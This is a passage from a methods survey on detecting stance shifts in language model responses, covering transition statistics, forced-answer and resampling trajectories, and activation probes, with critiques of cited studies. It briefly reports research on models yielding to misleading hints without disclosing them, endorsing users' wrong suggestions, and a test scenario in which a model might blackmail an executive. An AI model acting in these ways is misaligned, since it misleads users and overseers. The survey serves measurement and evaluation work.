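To test the assumption, the analyst divides every response into an early and a late part and makes a table for each. Suppose that 100 of the 200 hedges fall in each half, and that 5 of the early ones and 35 of the late ones lead to a reversal. If nothing had changed, each half would have about 20. A likelihood-ratio test compares the observed and expected counts:

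G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

The sum covers both outcomes (reversal or not) in both halves, and gives G² ≈ 31. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the transitions clearly differ between the halves. The pooled figure of 20% doesn't describe either half, since the separate figures are 5% and 35%.

*Lag-Sequential Categorical Data Analysis*, Draper and O'Connor's manual for statistical software, distinguishes this test of stationarity from a test of *homogeneity*. Both use the same arithmetic, but they support different conclusions because a stationarity test compares segments of one stream, such as the two halves of a response, while a homogeneity test compares different groups, such as responses from two models.

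If the test fails, the analyst should report the parts separately. *Nonstationary Data Should Not Be "Corrected"* (1982) criticizes a communication researcher, Ellis, for combining nonstationary data into one composite matrix. According to the essay, that matrix no longer consisted of one-step probabilities and had no legitimate interpretation.

A similar problem affects comparisons between models. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, represent a reasoning trace as a series of jumps around a tree of partial solutions and label each jump as calculation, verification or backtracking. They make a 3 × 3 table of transition probabilities for each trace and score the similarity of two tables from 0 to 1 using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They warn that a perfect score can hide differences in timing. Their example is a model that does all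 its derivations before verifying, compared with one that alternates, but those two would normally have different tables. A better example uses C for calculation and V for verification:

- Trace A: C V C V C C C C
- Trace B: C C C C V C V C

A and B each contain three transitions from C to C, two from C to V and two from V to C, so they get a perfect score even though the checking comes early in A and late in B. Separate tables for the two halves would show the difference.

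Failing a stationarity test is useful evidence when looking for stance shifts, because it means something changes between the parts. It doesn't show where the change happens, since the analyst chose the dividing point. A live monitor also can't divide a response at its midpoint, because the response's length isn't known until it ends.

### Dependent data, impossible transitions and repeated tests

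The formula for z assumes that the 1,000 transitions are independent, but transitions from one response share a prompt and a topic. One response that hedges and reverses twenty times could supply half of the 40 hedge-to-reverse transitions. A bootstrap over whole responses guards against this. The analyst draws a new sample of responses at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the statistic, and does this perhaps a thousand times. If the result depends on a few responses, it will vary widely from sample to sample.

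Pooling different kinds of response can also create an association unrelated to order. Suppose all 200 hedges and all 80 reversals come from hesitant responses, which supply 500 of the transitions, and the remaining transitions come from confident responses with neither code. Within the hesitant group, the expected count is 200 × 80 / 500 = 32, twice the pooled figure. The observed count of 40 is then only slightly high, and z falls from 7.0 to 2.0, because most of the apparent link between hedges and reversals came from the difference between the two kinds of response.

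A permutation test within responses deals with this. The analyst shuffles the codes inside each response, which keeps the mix of hedges and reversals but destroys their order, then recounts the hedge-to-reverse transitions. Repeating this many times gives the range of counts to expect from the mix alone. The test is more trustworthy than the formula when responses vary a lot, as they usually do.

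Some transitions are impossible by definition. If the analyst merges consecutive hedges into one, a hedge can never follow a hedge, and the table has a *structural zero* in that cell. This also makes the usual expected counts wrong for the other cells. With six equally common codes, the usual formula assigns each code one sixth of the transitions from any row. If a code cannot follow itself, each of the other five should get one fifth, so all five look more frequent than expected even when the order is random. Software such as Draper and O'Connor's lets the analyst mark the impossible cells in a grid of ones and zeros, then fits the expected counts to the remaining cells.

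Six codes also give 36 cells to test, so about two will pass the 5% threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by 36 to correct for this raises the required z to about 3.2 in either direction, and testing several lags raises it further. The problem is worse when researchers choose transitions by their results. *TRACE* (2026) tried every combination of "good" and "bad" transitions and kept the sets that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. The final sets also had to fit the theories behind the paper, and the choice may be sensible, but only new data can show how well they predict accuracy.

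The size of the codebook can also bias the estimates. In *The Relative Accuracy and Interpretability of Five Sequential Analysis Methods*, Lloyd, Yoder and colleagues (2016) simulated events with no real association and found that the number of event types influenced the traditional event-lag estimates. Their best remedy was to add pauses to the record. Text has no obvious equivalent of a pause, so it is safest to compare models only when their labels come from the same codebook.

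Resampling doesn't correct wrong labels, but expert labels for a sample can help. *LUCID* (2026) estimates transitions between logically sound steps. It uses expert judgments on some pairs of steps to correct an automated judge's verdicts on soundness. A similar correction should be possible for stance codes.

### One speaker instead of two

*Quantifying the dyadic interaction* defines interaction between two people as an exchange in which their actions influence and shape each other. Much of lag-sequential analysis measures that influence. Draper and O'Connor's software can test whether a husband and wife reciprocate each other's positive behaviour, and whether one partner's behaviour predicts the other's better than the reverse. Software can still compute these tests on a single response, but they lose their original meaning because there is no partner.

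Allison and Liker's warning about *autodependence*, the dependence of a person's behaviour on their own earlier behaviour, also applies differently to a single response. If a wife's negative remarks come in runs, a negative remark by her husband in the middle of a run can seem to provoke her next one, so analysts control for her earlier remarks. A single response has no partner whose influence must be separated out, so all of the dependence is autodependence, and that is what the analysis should measure.

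If z is high for reversals following hedges, the hedge might contribute to the reversal, since the model reads its own hedge when it writes the next sentence. Both could also result from something already happening inside the model. In the Sydney example, the probability that the imaginary probe assigns to "Sydney" falls at both hedges before the reversal, which fits either explanation. Counting transitions cannot show which is right, but an experimenter could remove the hedge and have the model continue from there.

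Labeling can also make two moves look linked. If a judge codes a neutral sentence as a hedge because a reversal follows it, this inflates the count of hedges followed by reversals. Codes made without the later text are therefore better for this analysis.

Models are much easier to sample repeatedly than couples. A researcher can run the same prompt a hundred times and get a hundred independent responses, but a couple's repeated arguments aren't independent because the couple remembers the earlier ones.

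### Backtracking bursts

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, used this advantage to study how backtracks cluster. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition 100 times each, giving 6,000 reasoning traces. The same model, with its reasoning mode turned off, then labelled each line of a trace as *continue*, *stall*, *backtrack* or *exit*, with a confidence score for each label. They counted a line as a backtrack if its backtrack score reached a threshold, and put two successive backtracks in the same burst if they started within 500 words of each other.

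The table gives their results for the 2024 problems with thresholds from 20 to 40. The ranges cover the different thresholds.

| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | almost 100% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Bursts of two or more, per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Share of backtracks inside such bursts | 70–73% | 92–93% |
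| Chance that a line is a backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4–5% | 21–25% |

Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success but that late clusters of them are a sign of trouble. They found the same qualitative pattern in 11 other combinations of model and dataset. The last row is the most convincing because it compares traces at the same relative position, which accounts for wrong traces being longer. The median position is harder to interpret because a shorter trace leaves less room for a late first backtrack.

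The burst figures have a different weakness. More backtracks produce more bursts even if their positions are random. In a trace of 10,000 words with five randomly placed backtracks, each has about a 34% chance of lying within 500 words of another. With twenty, the chance is about 86%. So some, and possibly most, of the difference in clustering could come from wrong traces having more backtracks. Shuffling the labels within each trace would show how much clustering to expect from the number of backtracks alone.

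A lag-sequential analysis would help here, but the study's timing and burst comparisons aren't one. They compare averages for correct and wrong traces, without expected transition counts or adjusted residuals.

The result of such a test would depend on the choice of lag. Lee, Queen and Zou found that backtracking in their ReasonOps traces nearly always lasted for a single span, so it would seldom follow itself at lag 1. Backtracks could still occur in bursts, because two backtracks 400 words apart can have many other steps between them, but an analyst would have to use longer lags to find the association.

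### Reasoning as six states

*Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) treats a reasoning trace as a path through six states: initialization, deduction, augmentation (such as recalling a fact or testing an example), uncertainty, backtracking and conclusion. GPT-4o-mini labelled traces from three open models on 30 mathematics problems and 50 science questions. Two people reviewed 10% of the labels, and the reported kappa was 0.89.

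For each pair of states, the study gives the probability that the second follows the first. When Phi-4-reasoning expressed uncertainty on the science questions, its next state was deduction 48% of the time, augmentation 44% and backtracking 7%. Shahariar and colleagues describe this as a productive use of uncertainty.

That interpretation needs a baseline. The study merged repeated states, so uncertainty couldn't follow itself, and allowed initialization only at the start, which left four possible next states. Conclusion can occur only once per trace and backtracking is rare, so deduction and augmentation had to follow most expressions of uncertainty whatever the model was doing. The 7% rate of backtracking after uncertainty may be more interesting. If backtracking made up only 2% of the transitions from other states, for example, it would be more than three times as likely after uncertainty.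 The study doesn't calculate expected counts or residuals, so like the burst study it is not a formal lag-sequential analysis.

In a later version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues report that the model's internal activity also reflects the states and transitions. They steer the model at sentence boundaries using estimates of which transitions are worthwhile. Successful steering would suggest that the states are useful, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty leads to backtracking more often than expected.

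### How close other studies come

Several other studies of reasoning traces calculate transitions without testing each one against chance. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) subtracts one reasoning condition's transition table from another's and finds larger differences in transitions that involve verifying and monitoring. *PRISM* (2026) estimates the probability of the next category from one or more preceding ones. This can distinguish a hedge after an assertion from a hedge after another hedge, but the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly as more preceding categories are included.

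*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) finds that transitions back and forth between exploring and monitoring are among the strongest signs that text comes from a reasoning trace rather than a final answer. This suggests that analysts should keep separate transition tables for traces and answers, since pooling them would mix two different patterns.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) formally tests whether transition probabilities over two steps match those predicted from single steps, and compares the mismatch with that in shuffled sequences. However, it applies the test to hidden states inferred by a model, and the test shows whether the sequence as a whole has a simple one-step memory, not whether one particular state follows another unusually often.

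Studies with several speakers are closer to the method's original use. *From Turns to Trajectories*, a 2026 conference poster, lists lag-sequential analysis among its methods and covers 1,618 coded turns from 251 conversations between human teachers and simulated students, some of them run by a GPT model. The probability that a teacher asked a question after a GPT student expressed emotion was 0.67. In *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026) simulated whole classroom discussions. They tested how often each behaviour occurred, correcting for multiple comparisons, but judged the transitions between behaviours by eye from heat maps.

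No published study appears to have used expected counts and adjusted residuals to test stance changes within single model responses. The calculation is easy once the text is labelled, so labelling is probably the main obstacle.

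## Measuring the answer a response is heading towards

Codes describe the sentences a model has already written. In the Sydney example, the fifth sentence is the first to name Canberra, but the model may have been likely to give that answer by the third or fourth. An analyst can measure this without access to activations by stopping the response at successive points and having the model answer at each one. This gives a series of numbers, one for each token or sentence.

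### Forced answers and resampled continuations

*Forced answering* cuts the response off and makes the model answer immediately. In a reasoning trace, the experimenter usually adds the marker that ends the trace and a phrase such as "The answer is", then reads the probabilities of the next token. For questions with four options, Goodfire takes the model's raw scores for the letters A to D and rescales them so they add up to 1.

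*Resampling* keeps the same opening but lets the model continue normally from the cut. The experimenter generates perhaps 100 continuations and calculates the share that end in each answer. These shares estimate the probability of each answer given that opening. This set of probabilities is the model's disposition at the cut, also called the *outcome distribution*.

Forcing an answer and resampling can give different results, because the first shows what the model would answer now and the second shows where it will probably end up. Suppose an analyst cuts the Sydney response after sentence 4, "Parliament may sit elsewhere." A forced answer might still favour Sydney, the only city in the text. But 85 of 100 continuations might end in Canberra, because the model usually goes on to recall where Parliament sits.

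Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, deliberately produced such a disagreement. They took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence that claimed an error and supplied a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When allowed to continue from the same points, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. An analyst using forced answers would therefore have recorded many reversals where resampling showed almost no change.

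Forcing an answer and resampling can attribute a change to different sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to 20 reasoning traces on hard mathematics problems, sampling 100 times at each sentence. Calculations changed the forced answers most. Under resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracks, mattered more. This makes sense if a plan almost always leads to a certain calculation. The distribution of resampled answers would then shift when the model adopts the plan, but the forced answer couldn't improve until the model had done the calculation.

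The outcome distribution also can't drift in a predictable direction, as Zhou and colleagues prove. (Mathematicians call such a series a martingale.) Suppose 70% of continuations currently end in Sydney, and the next sentence will move that share to either 90% or 10%. The current share is the average of the possible next shares, weighted by their probabilities, so the chance of a rise must be 75% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7).

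This holds when the model samples the response and the continuations in the same way. A steady fall within one response is then a series of small surprises in the same direction. If the share falls on average across many responses, the analyst probably selected them by how they ended.

### How forcing can disturb the answer

Forcing an answer puts the model in a situation it wouldn't have reached by itself. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, kept the first 10% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 500 mathematics problems. Forced answers were right for 34% of the problems, but for 70% of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations reached the right answer.

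One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations gave the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50, and its sign stayed wrong until 80% of the way through the trace. On another problem, whose answer is 256, forcing produced 4, an intermediate result.

Wang and Zhu's conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it is stronger than their evidence supports, because a free continuation also includes the rest of the reasoning. Eight correct continuations show that the model will probably reach the answer, but it may not have reached it yet. The gap shrinks to under 5 percentage points by 70% of the trace, as we would expect if most of the reasoning is complete by then.

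The wording used to demand an answer also matters. Wang and Zhu tried five phrases and found gaps of 39 to 94 points between the methods. The gaps were smallest for phrases that opened the kind of answer box used in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found less sensitivity in their setup. When a truncated trace also produced an answer without the forcing phrase, the two answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. It is sensible to try several phrases on the model under study before trusting any of them.

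Forcing the model to answer can also improve the answer. Goodfire notes that the model processes a few extra tokens before it answers, which lets it combine information from the earlier text. Sometimes the model keeps calculating instead of answering immediately. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes those cases so that answers reached by further calculation aren't counted as immediate.

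The advantage of forcing an answer is its low cost. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model forced to answer without any reasoning gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, at a fiftieth to a seventieth of the cost. That level of agreement may be good enough for a first pass, but a series of forced answers with this error rate would contain many spurious shifts.

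A forced answer can also change and then change back within a few sentences. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of traces from Qwen3 models and found about three of these brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They removed the flips by accepting a new answer only after it had held for *k* sentences in a row.

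For example, in the series S S C S S C C C, S is Sydney and C is Canberra. With *k* = 3, the smoothed series stays at S after the first C and changes to C at the eighth sentence, although the lasting change began at the sixth. The rule needs no later text, so it can run while the model is writing, but it detects a lasting change *k* − 1 sentences late.

Wide spacing between forced answers can cause the opposite problem, missed changes. Zhou and colleagues searched 240 traces for cases where the model had a correct answer early and lost it by the end. They found five when forcing an answer every 512 tokens and seven when forcing one every 256.

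### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues introduced a token-by-token form of resampling in 2024 under the name Forking Paths Analysis. It has three stages:

1. The model writes one response, always choosing the likeliest token. The experimenters record the probabilities of the alternatives at each position.
2. At each position, they try up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. After each one, the model writes 30 continuations.
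3. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation.

The outcome distribution at position *t* is an average over these tokens:

o_t(a) = Σ_w p(w) × o_{t,w}(a)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and o_{t,w}(a) is the share of continuations after w that end in answer a. In the example about the British head of state, suppose the model writes "2021" with probability 0.6 and "2024" with probability 0.4. If 90% of continuations after "2021" and 5% of those after "2024" end in the answer "Queen Elizabeth", the probability of that answer before the model writes the year is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once the model writes "2021", the probability rises to 0.9.

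Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by its own probability. Likely continuations already appear more often in the sample, so this seems to count their likelihood twice. Counting each sampled continuation equally is simpler and avoids this.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions each, and used a Bayesian change-point model to test each series for abrupt changes. The share of responses with at least one change varied widely:

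| Task | Responses with a change |
|---|---|
| CoinFlip (keeping track of a coin) | 0% |
| StoryCloze (writing a story towards one of two endings) | 7% |
| GSM8k (mathematics word problems) | 27% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 43% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% |

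With only 30 questions per task, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for MMLU runs from about 27% to 61%.

These changes can also occur without a stance shift in the text. One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, had the highest probability in the outcome distribution until token 34, where the response named Mia Sara instead and almost all the probability moved to her. The model's disposition changed at that token, but the text did not reverse itself, because it had not named anyone before.

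A flat series doesn't rule out forks either. In a separate analysis, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that the model would finish a response without sampling a token that greatly changed the outcome. On CoinFlip, that chance averaged only 20%, even though no response showed a change along the path the model took.

Looking for tokens where the model is uncertain would take much less compute, but it finds too many. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), the model can be very uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's", even though both lead to the same result. Showing that they do requires continuations from each.

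### Sudden leaps and gradual drift

In *Confidence Leaps in LLMs*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) argue that a model's confidence often rises in one jump. They divided reasoning traces into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph opened with a word like "Wait" or "However", and made the model give an answer after each chunk. They studied the traces in which the leading answer changed exactly once. When Qwen3-32B switched to the correct answer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probability of that answer rose by 0.69 on average. The switches were spread widely across the traces, so they can't be located with a fixed cut-off.

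How the traces were selected explains part of this result. Each trace was included because its leading answer changed between two chunks, and the probability of the new answer nearly always rises when that happens. The size of the rise is more informative, since a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 could also have changed the leading answer. But a chunk can contain several paragraphs, so a gradual rise within one chunk would look like a sudden one.

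Tikhonov and colleagues also report that large rises occur almost only in switches to the correct answer. Their measure tracks only the correct answer's probability, which must fall when the model abandons that answer. A monitor that isn't given the correct answer could detect an equally large rise in the probability of a wrong one.

They use the leaps to stop the model's reasoning early, as soon as any option gains more than a threshold. The best threshold ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 across three models and two datasets, and 0.21 is a small rise to call a leap. They chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same data for which they report results, so the reported accuracy changes, from none to a gain of 8.7 points, are likely to be optimistic.

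Another experiment gave Qwen's reasoning to a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and forced it to answer. Its accuracy was 41.79% with the text up to the chunk before the switch and 70.59% with the switching chunk included. Tikhonov and colleagues take this as evidence that the chunk contains an insight another model can use. However, gpt-oss-20b's agreement with Qwen's final answer rose to 88.24%, well above its accuracy, so in at least 17.65% of cases it gave the same wrong answer as Qwen. Some chunks may state or strongly imply an answer, which gpt-oss-20b then copies.

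Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a much more gradual pattern. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and picked 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 continuations after the first sentence of the trace, 100 after the first two, and so on.

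The share that ended in the hinted answer usually rose over the whole trace instead of jumping at one sentence. In 2026, Macar and colleagues described this as "no single pivot point". They think the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

These traces were also selected. Every one ended in the hinted answer, so that answer's share had to rise somewhere. But the selection doesn't determine whether the rise was gradual or sudden, and Macar and colleagues measured the share at every sentence, which is finer than measuring by chunk. The two findings are compatible. They come from different questions and kinds of measurement, and a rise over ten sentences can appear as one jump if all ten fall in the same chunk.

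Averaging over many traces can make abrupt changes look gradual. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), forced answers gave an agent's eventual action a mean probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. Single jumps at different points in different traces could produce the same rise. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, which is better evidence against a single jump.

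Averages over position can also mislead because short traces drop out. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points, but the average fell because many easy problems had finished and were no longer counted. A falling curve of this kind doesn't mean that individual responses are switching away from correct answers.

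Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, offer a way to measure the shape of each trace separately. They sampled 16 continuations every 16 tokens from 16 models, and calculated how far the outcome distribution moved at each step. If J is the size of a step and K is the number of steps, their measure of how evenly the movement is spread is

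PR = (Σ J)² / (K Σ J²)

Suppose the probability of Canberra rises by 0.8 over eight steps. If it rises by 0.1 at each step, PR is 0.64 / (8 × 0.08) = 1. If the whole rise comes in one step, PR is 0.64 / (8 × 0.64) = 0.125. In the study, PR varied more among traces from the same model on the same task than among the models' averages. So it may be a mistake to ask whether models in general change their answers suddenly or gradually.

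They also explain why it isn't enough to track entropy, a common measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If the probabilities move from 90% Sydney and 10% Canberra to the reverse, the leading answer changes but the entropy stays the same.

### Outcomes other than multiple choice

Resampling works for any outcome that a person or a program can recognize in a finished response. For a request the model might refuse, the outcome can be "complies" or "refuses". For a disputed claim, it can be "endorses", "rejects" or "withholds judgement". The analyst samples continuations as before and has a judge classify each one.

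Yamaguchi and colleagues did this for refusals by sampling ten continuations after each sentence of a trace and scoring how far each response complied. They chose 32 prompts per model for which compliance varied between traces but hardly varied once a trace was complete. The first few sentences largely determined compliance in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whereas it was determined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

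Small differences in the first sentence could determine whether the distilled model complied. On a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 after an opening in which the model was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, but 0.00 after one in which someone "is asking me" how to do it. Both sentences would probably get the code *other*, so the text labels would not distinguish them.

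*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied whether models endorse a user's wrong suggestion. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested a wrong answer involving tidal waves. When forced to answer, the model initially favoured the correct option by about 220 to 1, but once its response included a sentence about the village, it favoured the user's option by about 11 to 1.

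Duszenko also sampled 20 continuations from each sentence, and counted a sentence as an anchor if it changed the share of correct answers by at least 50 points. Of the traces that ended in agreement with the user, 87% contained an anchor, compared with 13% of those that resisted. A single turning point in each trace would contrast with the hint experiment, but the anchor counts don't suggest one. There were 1,462 anchors that lowered accuracy, and the percentages imply that only about 140 traces contained any anchor, so those traces averaged at least ten each. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points ten times unless it recovers in between, so either the outcome swung back and forth repeatedly or many of the anchors are measurement errors.

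Macar and colleagues used finer categories for a scenario in which a model might blackmail an executive. A judge sorted the responses into six types, ranging from accepting the situation, through making a professional appeal, to explicit blackmail. When the outcome is a phrase, such as a search query, there may be no fixed list of categories. Datta and colleagues converted each query into a vector and measured how closely the vectors aligned using cosine similarity. They treated two queries as the same answer if their similarity was at least about 0.9.

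Forced answering is harder to adapt because the way an answer is forced can change it. Adding "Sure, here is" to test whether a model will comply makes it more likely to comply, and asking a yes-or-no question about a claim removes the option of withholding judgement. A less intrusive method for a reasoning model is to end its reasoning trace early, let it write its whole response, and have a judge classify that response. This still prevents further reasoning, but it doesn't supply the first words of the answer.

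The categories also have to suit the shift being studied. For example, if the study is about refusals that begin partway through a response, the judge needs a separate category for responses that comply at first and then decline.

### Sampling error and cost

Resampling produces a noisy series because each share is estimated from a limited number of continuations. The last column below gives the standard error when the true share is 50%, where the error is largest.

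| Study | Where it samples | Continuations per point | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | every sentence | 10 | 16 points |
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | every 16 tokens | 16 | 13 points |
| Duszenko | every sentence | 20 | 11 points |
| Bogdan and colleagues | every sentence | 100 | 5 points |

The error in the difference between two neighbouring estimates is about 1.4 times the error in a single estimate. With 16 continuations and two equally likely answers, neighbouring estimates differ by about 14 points on average even if nothing has changed. Over eight steps, these differences add up to more than the 80-point rise in the example above. This noise is spread fairly evenly across the steps, so it makes a sudden change look more gradual.

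Sampling more continuations reduces the noise but takes a lot of compute. Forking Paths Analysis used about a million tokens per response, which cost roughly $2 with GPT-3.5. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If each continuation brings the trace to about the same total length, sampling 100 from every sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens per trace. Macar and colleagues consider their version better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

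They also used a design that needed less compute to study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces, sampled one continuation from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. This showed which kinds of sentence tended to change the decision about whether to interview the applicant. However, one continuation per sentence isn't enough to locate the change in any particular trace.

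To find the change in a single response with a moderate amount of computation, an analyst could first sample at widely spaced points, then sample at more points between neighbours whose outcomes clearly differ. This method would miss cases where the model changes its answer and changes it back between two of the original points.

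## Reading stance from activations token by token

A probe takes much less compute than resampling because it reads activations that the model already computes as it writes. For the Sydney response, it could give a probability of "Sydney" at every token. It is hard to make sure that this probability tracks the model's disposition rather than something else that changes along the response, such as the topic or the number of words written so far.

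### Three kinds of probe

Let h_t be the activation at token t in one layer. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · h_t + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the probabilities fit the labels. With more than two answers, the probe has a set of weights for each answer and uses softmax to turn the totals into probabilities that add up to 1.

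A *difference-of-means direction* only requires averages:

d = (mean h where the response ends in A) − (mean h where it ends in another answer)

The score at token t is d · h_t, which is high when the activation resembles those from responses that end in A. Researchers can also add d to the activations during generation to push the model towards A, which is called *steering*. d includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so if the responses that end in A also tend to be longer, d will partly measure length. A linear probe, by contrast, can learn to ignore a difference that doesn't help it separate the groups.

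An *attention probe* reads every token up to t instead of only the latest one. It gives each token a weight, averages the activations using those weights, and predicts the answer from the average:

α_i = e^(q · h_i) / Σ_j e^(q · h_j)

p_t = softmax(V Σ_i α_i h_i)

The sums run over tokens 1 to t. Training sets q, which determines how much each token counts, and V, which converts the average into a score for each answer. If q · h is 4 for one token and 0 for nine others, that token gets 86% of the weight.

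### Why single-token probes failed on long traces

Goodfire compared linear and attention probes on DeepSeek-R1's traces for four-option questions. Each probe predicted the model's final answer from every position in the trace. On average, the attention probe was right 88.0% of the time and the linear probe 31.9%, with chance at about 28%.

Goodfire's explanation is that no single token reliably encodes the answer. The model can attend to earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to copy its current answer into every token's vector. A linear probe applied to a comma, for example, may find nothing. An attention probe can learn which tokens do encode the answer and give them most of the weight.

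A linear probe can still read the answer easily at a well-chosen token. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes only on the last token before the reasoning begins. On most tasks, these probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Steering along the probe's direction changed the answer in over half of cases. The problem in long traces is therefore using one set of weights at every position, not using a linear probe.

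The training settings may also explain part of the gap Goodfire found. Goodfire chose the settings that worked best for attention probes, whose accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 88.0% depending on the settings, and used the same ones for the linear probe. A linear probe tuned separately might have done better, but probably not by enough to close the 56-point gap.

Goodfire also trained an attention probe on random labels. That probe scored 28.2%, and Goodfire concluded that its real probes read out information instead of computing the answer themselves. This control is weaker evidence than it appears, because random labels have no pattern that could carry over to new questions. Any probe trained on them would score at chance, however much computation it did.

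Earlier tokens continue to influence an attention probe's output, which makes shifts harder to locate. Suppose the token with 86% of the weight supports Sydney. After 100 more tokens with q · h = 0, it still has 33%. If a token supporting Canberra then arrives with q · h = 4, each of the two tokens gets 25%, and the probe's output is roughly balanced between the cities even if the model has fully switched. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) limits this effect by giving its attention probe only a fixed number of recent sentences.

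### From stored activations to a trajectory

To train a probe, an analyst first samples many responses and stores the activations. Goodfire stored every layer at every token. Scalena and colleagues kept only the last token of each sentence, which takes far less space but can't locate a shift within a sentence.

The next step is to label the tokens. The simplest way is to give every token the response's final answer as its label. The Sydney response would then be labelled "Canberra" throughout, even where it asserts Sydney. These labels are still useful because, with enough data, the probe learns to estimate the distribution of final answers. If 80% of the responses with similar activations end in Sydney, its best prediction for Sydney is 0.8. But if reversals are rare in the training data, the probe will have few examples of what comes before one.

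Scalena and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and forced the model to answer. They labelled the sentence *no-guess* if the model wasn't confident of any answer, *mid-guess* if it was confident of an answer that it later dropped, and *final-guess* if it was confident of its eventual answer. These labels are better for studying shifts, but the researchers acknowledge that the probe can learn any distortion that forcing an answer introduces.

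The analyst then trains the probe on opening segments of traces, varying their length. A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to find the sentence that states the answer, and it would be useless halfway through a trace. To prevent this, Goodfire cut each training trace at a random point.

All tokens from one question should go into the same set, either training or test. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations and usually the same label, so a random split of tokens would test the probe on near-copies of its training examples. For the same reason, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions.

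The layer should also be chosen without the test data. Goodfire's probes could read DeepSeek-R1's answer from about layer 20 onwards. Goodfire published test accuracies for the best layer and settings, so the 88% may be slightly high. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, avoid this bias by choosing the layer using only the training data each time they hold out a group of problems. This precaution made almost no difference to their results, because they chose layer 18 of a small Qwen model in all 30 rounds. The bias is likely to be larger when accuracy varies erratically between layers, as it did for some of Goodfire's smaller models.

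*Calibration* means that when the probe gives an answer a probability of 0.8, about 80% of those responses end in that answer. The usual fix for an overconfident probe is to divide its scores by a constant, chosen on held-out responses, before the softmax. Checking early and late tokens separately is sensible because overconfidence at the start and underconfidence at the end can cancel out in the average. Goodfire's DeepSeek-R1 probe was well calibrated on general-knowledge questions and on the harder GPQA science questions, but its GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA.

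A signal can also rank cases well but have a badly placed threshold. Villuri and colleagues tested the small Qwen model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It output "YES" every time, although half were invalid. Yet the gap between its scores for "YES" and "NO" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. Correcting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. On a new dataset, a probe's score might likewise rise and fall in the right places without ever crossing the 0.5 threshold.

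The trained probe can run on every token in a single pass. An attention probe doesn't need to reprocess the whole response at each token, since it can update both of its sums by adding one term.

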